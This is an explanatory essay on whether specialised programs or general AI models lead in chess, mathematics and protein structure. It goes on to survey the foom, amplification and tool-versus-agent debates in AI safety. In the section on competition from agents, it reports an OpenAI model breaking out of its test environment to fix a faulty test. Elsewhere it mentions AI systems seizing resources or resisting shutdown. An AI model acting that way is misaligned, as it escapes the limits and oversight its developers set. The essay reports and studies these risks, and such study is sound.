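The specialised programs still influenced the general ones. Hassabis says AlphaProof laid the foundation for DeepMind's most capable general models, and that Deep Think achieved its gold-medal result with an approach inspired by AlphaGo. A method developed for a narrow system can therefore help a general model overtake narrow systems.

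### Protein structure and the end of the AlphaFold team

The leading programs for predicting protein structure, including EnsembleFold and the newer programs that beat AlphaFold 3 on antibodies, are specialised. One of these, ESMFold2, belongs to a family of programs built on a "language model", but that model handles protein sequences and cannot answer questions in English.

Adding the public protein structures to a general model's training data would give it no more measured structures than AlphaFold had, and a model designed for text lacks AlphaFold's ways of comparing related sequences and keeping distances within a protein consistent. Broad knowledge of biology probably helps little with placing thousands of atoms to within an ångström. Hassabis describes a future general model that might find a protein's structure by calling AlphaFold as a tool.

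The Financial Times reported in the summer of 2026 that DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team, which some readers may take as a sign that general models have made such programs obsolete. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic, which develops the general model Claude. According to Randolph, some other members also left, and the rest moved to other projects at Google or to Isomorphic Labs. A DeepMind spokesperson said that many of these moves had happened more than a year earlier. AlphaFold's public database and prediction server remain available.

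John Moult, co-founder of CASP, called DeepMind's decision "not surprising". He thought the company had chosen structure prediction because it offered a clean test of success, had passed it, and was ready for another mission. Randolph adds that researchers elsewhere had already reproduced and extended much of AlphaFold's work, so the team's end may have little effect on the field.

Neither explanation involves a general model predicting structures better than AlphaFold. Jumper's move to a company that builds general models is not evidence that one does, since people change employers for many reasons. Moult also says that "a whole string" of related problems remains unsolved. Researchers still struggle, for example, to predict how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules bind to them.

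### What decides which kind of system leads

Three features might explain why specialists lead in some domains and general models in others.

| Feature | Chess | Mathematics | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a computer provide cheap practice? | Yes, without limit | Partly: it can check formal proofs, but good problems are scarcer | No, new measurements need a laboratory |
| Main form of the data | Board positions | Text and symbols | Sequences and 3D coordinates |
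| Value of broad knowledge | Low | High | Low for predicting a structure |
| Leader in late 2026 | Specialised engines | General models | Specialised programs |

The cost of practice does not by itself predict whether specialised or general models lead. Specialised models lead both in chess, where practice costs least, and in protein structure, where it costs most. Cheap practice does let a small specialised model become very strong, as with Braun's chess program, which cost $43.20 to train. Automatic checking can also help general models, because developers can use it to train them on mathematics and code.

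The form of the data and the value of broad knowledge are both consistent with the results in all three domains. General models lead where people express most of the subject in text and where ideas from elsewhere are useful. These two features always occur together in the three cases, so the cases do not show which matters more. Robotics separates them to some extent. Its data is largely images and movements, yet in the Open X-Embodiment project, training on data from many kinds of robot helped laboratories that had little data of their own.

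Money and attention probably matter as well. Companies have spent far more on general models than on specialised ones, and a general model could overtake the specialised one in a domain if a company trained it intensively on that domain. The leaders in the table could therefore change, as they did in mathematics between 2024 and 2025.

Even if general models catch up in a domain, specialists may remain much cheaper to use. In the Game Arena tests, Gemini 4 Carbon cost about 16 cents per chess move, or $6.40 for 40 moves. Bhaskar and colleagues often paid more than $15 per game for GPT-5.6 Sol. Stockfish is free and runs on a home computer. This supports Goldfeder and colleagues' point that users will abandon models that are too expensive or unreliable for the task.

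### General models that use specialised tools

A general model that can use specialised programs does not have to match them. In March 2026, Hassabis proposed that the next generation of AI systems should call on specialised tools such as AlphaFold. He considers DeepMind's scientific programs impressive but too specialised to produce the largest breakthroughs alone. In this plan, the general model would look for connections between subjects and suggest hypotheses, while specialised programs would supply particular results.

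Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to build the strongest possible specialists and, where necessary, combine them into larger systems with carefully engineered coordination. They disagree with Hassabis about whether a single general mind is the right goal, but under both proposals a specialist would predict protein structures.

QUEEN, one such combination, plays far better than the general models in its test and can explain its moves, which Leela cannot. But its explanations are less reliable than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, used as an automated judge, scored explanations for accuracy and appropriate use of chess concepts. It gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 and itself 3.61. It may have favoured its own style, but it also scored Gemini 3.1 Pro higher than QUEEN, at 3.30.

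A general model that uses a tool can also pass on the tool's mistakes. If it used AlphaFold to predict the shape of the rarer version of the human protein BCCIP, it would get the wrong shape with a high confidence score. To detect the error, it would need other evidence, such as a laboratory measurement or a published warning about that protein.

General models can also build specialised tools. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) describes chess engines that AI coding agents wrote in many programming languages. The best one, written in Java, reached a rating of about 2,096 in games against five engines of known strength. Results varied widely even within one language, and another Java engine reached only about 1,509. The best engine's rating is close to the one Bhaskar and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol for its own play, though the two scales may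 differ. A general model's broad knowledge includes decades of published advice on how to program a chess engine, though that knowledge may do little for the model's own play.

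## What these systems are taken to show about general AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence that general AI could improve very suddenly. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, and the engineer Eric Drexler argue that specialised, tightly controlled systems could provide most of AI's benefits, so nobody needs to build an autonomous general AI.

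### The argument from speed

In 2008, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on whether one AI system could quickly overtake the rest of the world, a scenario Yudkowsky called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, mainly because an AI that improved its own design could use the better design to make further improvements. Hanson expected many companies to build many specialised parts, with none getting far ahead.

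When DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero nine years later, Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted it as evidence against Hanson:

1. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge that people had built up over centuries, and it played better than the programs that did.
2. Its design was simple, and one laboratory built it without specialised parts from other companies.
3. Go programs went from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, and AlphaGo Zero needed only three days of training.
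4. None of this required a program that redesigns itself.
5. General ability could therefore also rise abruptly.

Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo is not a general AI and offered this as evidence, not proof.

Go is an unusual case for the claim about human knowledge because its rules contain everything a player needs. A program can therefore rediscover centuries of strategy by playing, but it could not discover a drug's side effects through self-play. Yudkowsky expected this objection and replied that people also needed centuries to learn Go, even though it is a closed system. A fast learner might still quickly absorb the facts about the outside world that people gathered slowly and recorded, just as people learn them from one another.

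Hanson's main reply about the simple design was that computer science already has many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most real problems still need complicated combinations of tools, and Hanson thought the details of those combinations mattered more than any single design. Success at Go doesn't show how many tools are still missing. Some readers answered that AlphaGo Zero had also made other tools unnecessary, since one network and one training method replaced several hand-built parts of AlphaGo.

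Hanson asked how fast one system could improve across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network could play only Go.

The three days of training are less impressive given that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in that time, which would take about 560 years at one game an hour. The result supports Yudkowsky's argument for tasks that a computer can simulate, but not for tasks where each trial needs a laboratory or a factory.

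Fast progress does not require a sudden leap in method. Jones's Hex programs improved smoothly with more compute, and smooth improvement can still cover the whole range of human skill in days if that range is narrow. Yudkowsky admitted he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, but shortly before the match with Lee Sedol, forecasters on two public prediction sites gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning.

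Hanson agreed that either view would be hard to disprove, but according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, two kinds of evidence could change his view of intelligence: examples of big, sudden innovations that greatly improved a system, and evidence of important design differences between human brains and those of other primates.

### Amplification and imitation

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want), saw AlphaGo Zero as a model for training general AI safely. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, describes a repeated cycle:

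1. Start with a weak system that can answer simple questions.
2. Use it many times to answer a harder question, for example by splitting the question into parts, answering each and combining the answers. Christiano calls this amplification.
3. Train the system to give the combined answer directly.
4. Repeat the process with the improved system.

In AlphaGo Zero, tree search amplifies the network, which learns to imitate the results. Christiano's method is attractive for general AI because ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward that captures what people want, and nobody knows how to write one for broad tasks. His method instead needs a way to make a system more capable without making its aims worse. Letting a well-intentioned system think for longer might work, but tree search would not be suitable, because a powerful search for a simple goal in the real world could find harmful ways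 to reach it. At the time, Christiano put the chance at "perhaps as high as 50%" that this strategy could eventually produce harmless systems as capable as the best reinforcement learners.

A game of Go always has a winner, however badly both sides play, so the result can always be used to correct the network. A system that splits up questions and answers the parts, as Christiano proposed, has no such check. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded in this respect. QUEEN, a chess model that learns from its own merged analyses, follows much the same cycle as his proposal, but its developers used the chess engine Stockfish to discard bad results, and most broad questions have no comparable tool for checking answers.

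Yudkowsky objected that a system made of well-behaved parts need not behave well as a whole, because perhaps no part understands what the whole is doing. The imitation step is also risky, because a network can copy the amplified system in ordinary cases but differ from it in rare ones, much as KataGo's network judged most positions well but misjudged large rings. Supporters hope to catch such errors by searching for inputs that cause them and by examining how the network works. But a network that passes these tests might be less capable than one trained without them, so companies might not use it.

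### General models since 2017

Progress in general models has supported Yudkowsky's view that AI designs can be simple, since language models use one fairly simple kind of network for a huge range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues list recent work by AI systems, including mathematical proofs, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. In 2017 Hanson estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks much too long.

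The evidence on how much AI needs human knowledge is mixed. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves, language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so Hanson was right that accumulated culture matters. But the models absorbed much of that culture in single training runs, as Yudkowsky had suggested an AI might.

The record of how AI has progressed is closer to Hanson's view. Genewein and colleagues estimate that for about a decade, the compute a dollar buys has grown steadily by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by at least 3. Together these multiply effective compute by about 11 each year. The gains in efficiency came mostly from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Several companies also have general models of similar strength, so no single laboratory is far ahead of the others.

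Yudkowsky later said that AI development had gone further toward simple, fast-scaling systems than even the original foom argument predicted. He also concluded, less alarmingly, that if systems can get somewhat past human level through compute alone, without redesigning themselves, the world might spend some time with AI that is very capable but not yet superintelligent.

Self-improvement could still make progress abrupt. Suppose AI researchers' output doubles after one year because AI does part of the work, and each further doubling takes half as long as the last. The doublings take 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, so infinitely many would fit into two years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth and expect physical and practical limits to stop it well before that point, but nobody knows where those limits lie. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research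 would not be enough to produce superintelligence in every domain. This argument applies Hanson's objection to AI research, which is itself only one kind of task.

### The case for tools

A tool, in this debate, is an AI system that provides information or does a limited job while people make the important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the idea, gave the example of Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route while the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would calculate the best action and carry it out. AlphaFold is a tool because it predicts a structure and the biologist decides what to do with it.

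Aguirre makes the case for such systems in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025):

1. The greatest danger comes from systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. A system with only one of these is much easier to control, and AlphaGo is an example of one that is capable but narrow.
2. Some of the most capable systems are already narrow, including those for scientific prediction, image recognition and games.
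3. Such tools can greatly speed up the work of human experts, so society doesn't need artificial experts to replace them.
4. If general AI offers something more, people can wait until they know how to build it safely. A catastrophe could not be undone.
5. Governments should therefore prevent the development of superhuman general AI and encourage tools.

Aguirre admits that cures for disease would take longer on this path and calls this "a real cost". Whether waiting is worth that cost depends on the risks. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if companies rush, *q* the chance if they wait, and *d* the share of the benefits lost through delay. If a catastrophe destroys all the benefits, waiting is better when

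(1 − q)(1 − d) > 1 − p.

If rushing carries a 10% risk and waiting a 1% risk, waiting is better when the delay loses less than about 9% of the benefits. If the risk from rushing is only 2%, that limit drops to about 1%. People who think the danger is small can therefore accept Aguirre's reasoning and still prefer to go ahead, particularly since those who die during the delay never receive the benefits.

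In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) reaches a similar view through a different argument, one that places no limit on capability. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform particular tasks. AI research also consists of tasks, so some services could develop new ones. The collection could then learn to do anything a general AI could, at a superhuman level, without any single agent in charge. Agents are one of many products in this model and do not drive progress.

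Since 2025, campaigners have based public demands on parts of this case. A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names the political strategist Steve Bannon among the statement's backers. In March 2026, a coalition that included faith groups, labour unions and conservative media figures issued the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which calls for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" rather than a race to replace people.

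### Work that AlphaFold cannot do

Many valuable tasks have neither the exact rules that AlphaZero needs nor the measured answers that AlphaFold learned from. For example, a government can't use a simulator to determine whether it has negotiated a good treaty, and no database contains the right research plan for every disease. AlphaFold's success is therefore little evidence about whether narrow systems could do most of what people want from AI.

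Aguirre and Drexler do not rely on narrow systems alone. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, another chapter of the same work, Aguirre defines "Tool AI" as a combination of narrow AI, general models at about human level, and guaranteed control. A general model could help with the treaty while people made the decisions. This answers the objection, but the proposal then depends less on AlphaFold and more on keeping general models under control.

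Someone must also choose the problems and put the answers to use. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit on what a faster tool can achieve. If a step takes a share *f* of the total time and a tool makes that step *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. Suppose finding a protein's structure takes one year of a ten-year drug project. Even if AlphaFold reduces that year to nothing, the project is only 1/0.9, or 1.11, times as fast. The remaining nine years go on choosing the target, making the drug, testing it on patients and getting approval. New medicine can depend on whole industries as well. MRI scanners, for instance, needed large supplies of liquid helium, which extra medical research alone would not have provided.

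For this reason, some critics expect general agents to improve health far more than AlphaFold will. Aguirre answers that the world already has millions of talented people to do the rest of the work, and that tools can help them too. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the remaining time is spent on thinking, which general AI could speed up, rather than on trials, which take years no matter who runs them.

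Drexler would give even the planning to AI. His later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, compares the arrangement to how large organisations work. Several AI systems propose competing plans, others criticise them, and people choose one. Specialised systems then carry out parts of the chosen plan, each with a fixed task and budget, while others monitor the results. A system with a limited job gains little from seizing resources or resisting shutdown, whereas both would help a system with an open-ended goal.

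Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, doubts that dividing up the work avoids the danger. He thinks that either none of the services has the kind of intelligence that matters, and they achieve little, or one of them does, and it brings the whole control problem with it. The system that writes the plans is the most likely to have that intelligence. Drexler relies on rival systems to expose a harmful plan before people approve it. That would work only if the rival systems can work out what the plan would do and don't share the planning system's weaknesses. Go programs trained in similar ways shared the ring weakness, so using several systems doesn't guarantee that their weaknesses differ.

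### Competition from agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will abandon tool AIs even if such tools would be safer. By Amdahl's law, if a person accounts for half the delay in each decision of a share-trading program, speeding up the program can never more than double the speed of decisions. This limit disappears if the person is removed. Gwern also points to "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess engines. The human partner contributed a great deal at first, but by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

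Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent:

1. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to take no action except giving an answer.
2. It can also choose what to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiments to run.
3. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, and usually better.

Gwern cites AlphaGo, which reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only when it began to learn from its own games. Aguirre cites it as an example of a safe tool. Both descriptions fit, because AlphaGo chooses its own actions but can act only on a Go board. Learning from its own actions made AlphaGo stronger without making it dangerous, so Gwern's example doesn't show that strong performance requires freedom to act in the wider world.

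AlphaFold is a partial counterexample, because it surpassed earlier programs by learning from a fixed collection of data. Some of Gwern's critics say the same of language models, which gain most of their ability by predicting existing text. Gwern also expects reinforcement learning to expose the gaps that human data leaves in a system's knowledge, but KataGo kept its weakness despite playing vast numbers of games against itself.

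The economic argument has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that companies are building agents because customers want them. It adds that training for harder tasks tends to make systems act more like agents. Its example is an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. Drexler sees the same products as teams of components working on limited tasks, not as agents with lasting goals of their own. A coding agent that spends a day on one program and then stops fits Drexler's description, provided it stays within the task.

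Drexler also expects competition to put little pressure on leaders to hand over strategic decisions, because AI can give them good advice quickly and leave the choice to them. That is more plausible for a government planning an energy policy than for an army under attack. Aguirre doesn't expect the market to favour tools on its own and wants laws to change the incentives. In the May 2026 podcast *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre called for legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation. These measures would have to bind every leading developer, because a company or country that ignored them could gain the advantages Gwern describes.

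### Dangerous specialists

A narrow system with no autonomy or goals of its own can still be dangerous if someone misuses it. A model that designs proteins to block a virus might also help someone design a more harmful virus or a toxin, even if it can do nothing outside biology.

Aguirre accepts that tools are not inherently safe, comparing them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. Today, someone who wants a new chemical weapon has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to help. A capable AI tool could supply the expertise without the need for persuasion. Drexler likewise warns that AI services could empower "bad actors".

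Aguirre proposes restricting the release of the most dangerous models, as governments restrict details of nuclear weapons. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can usually remove its safeguards. But much of the progress since AlphaFold 2 has spread through open release. Regulators would have to decide which biological models are too dangerous to publish, and they could not decide this from a model's narrowness alone.
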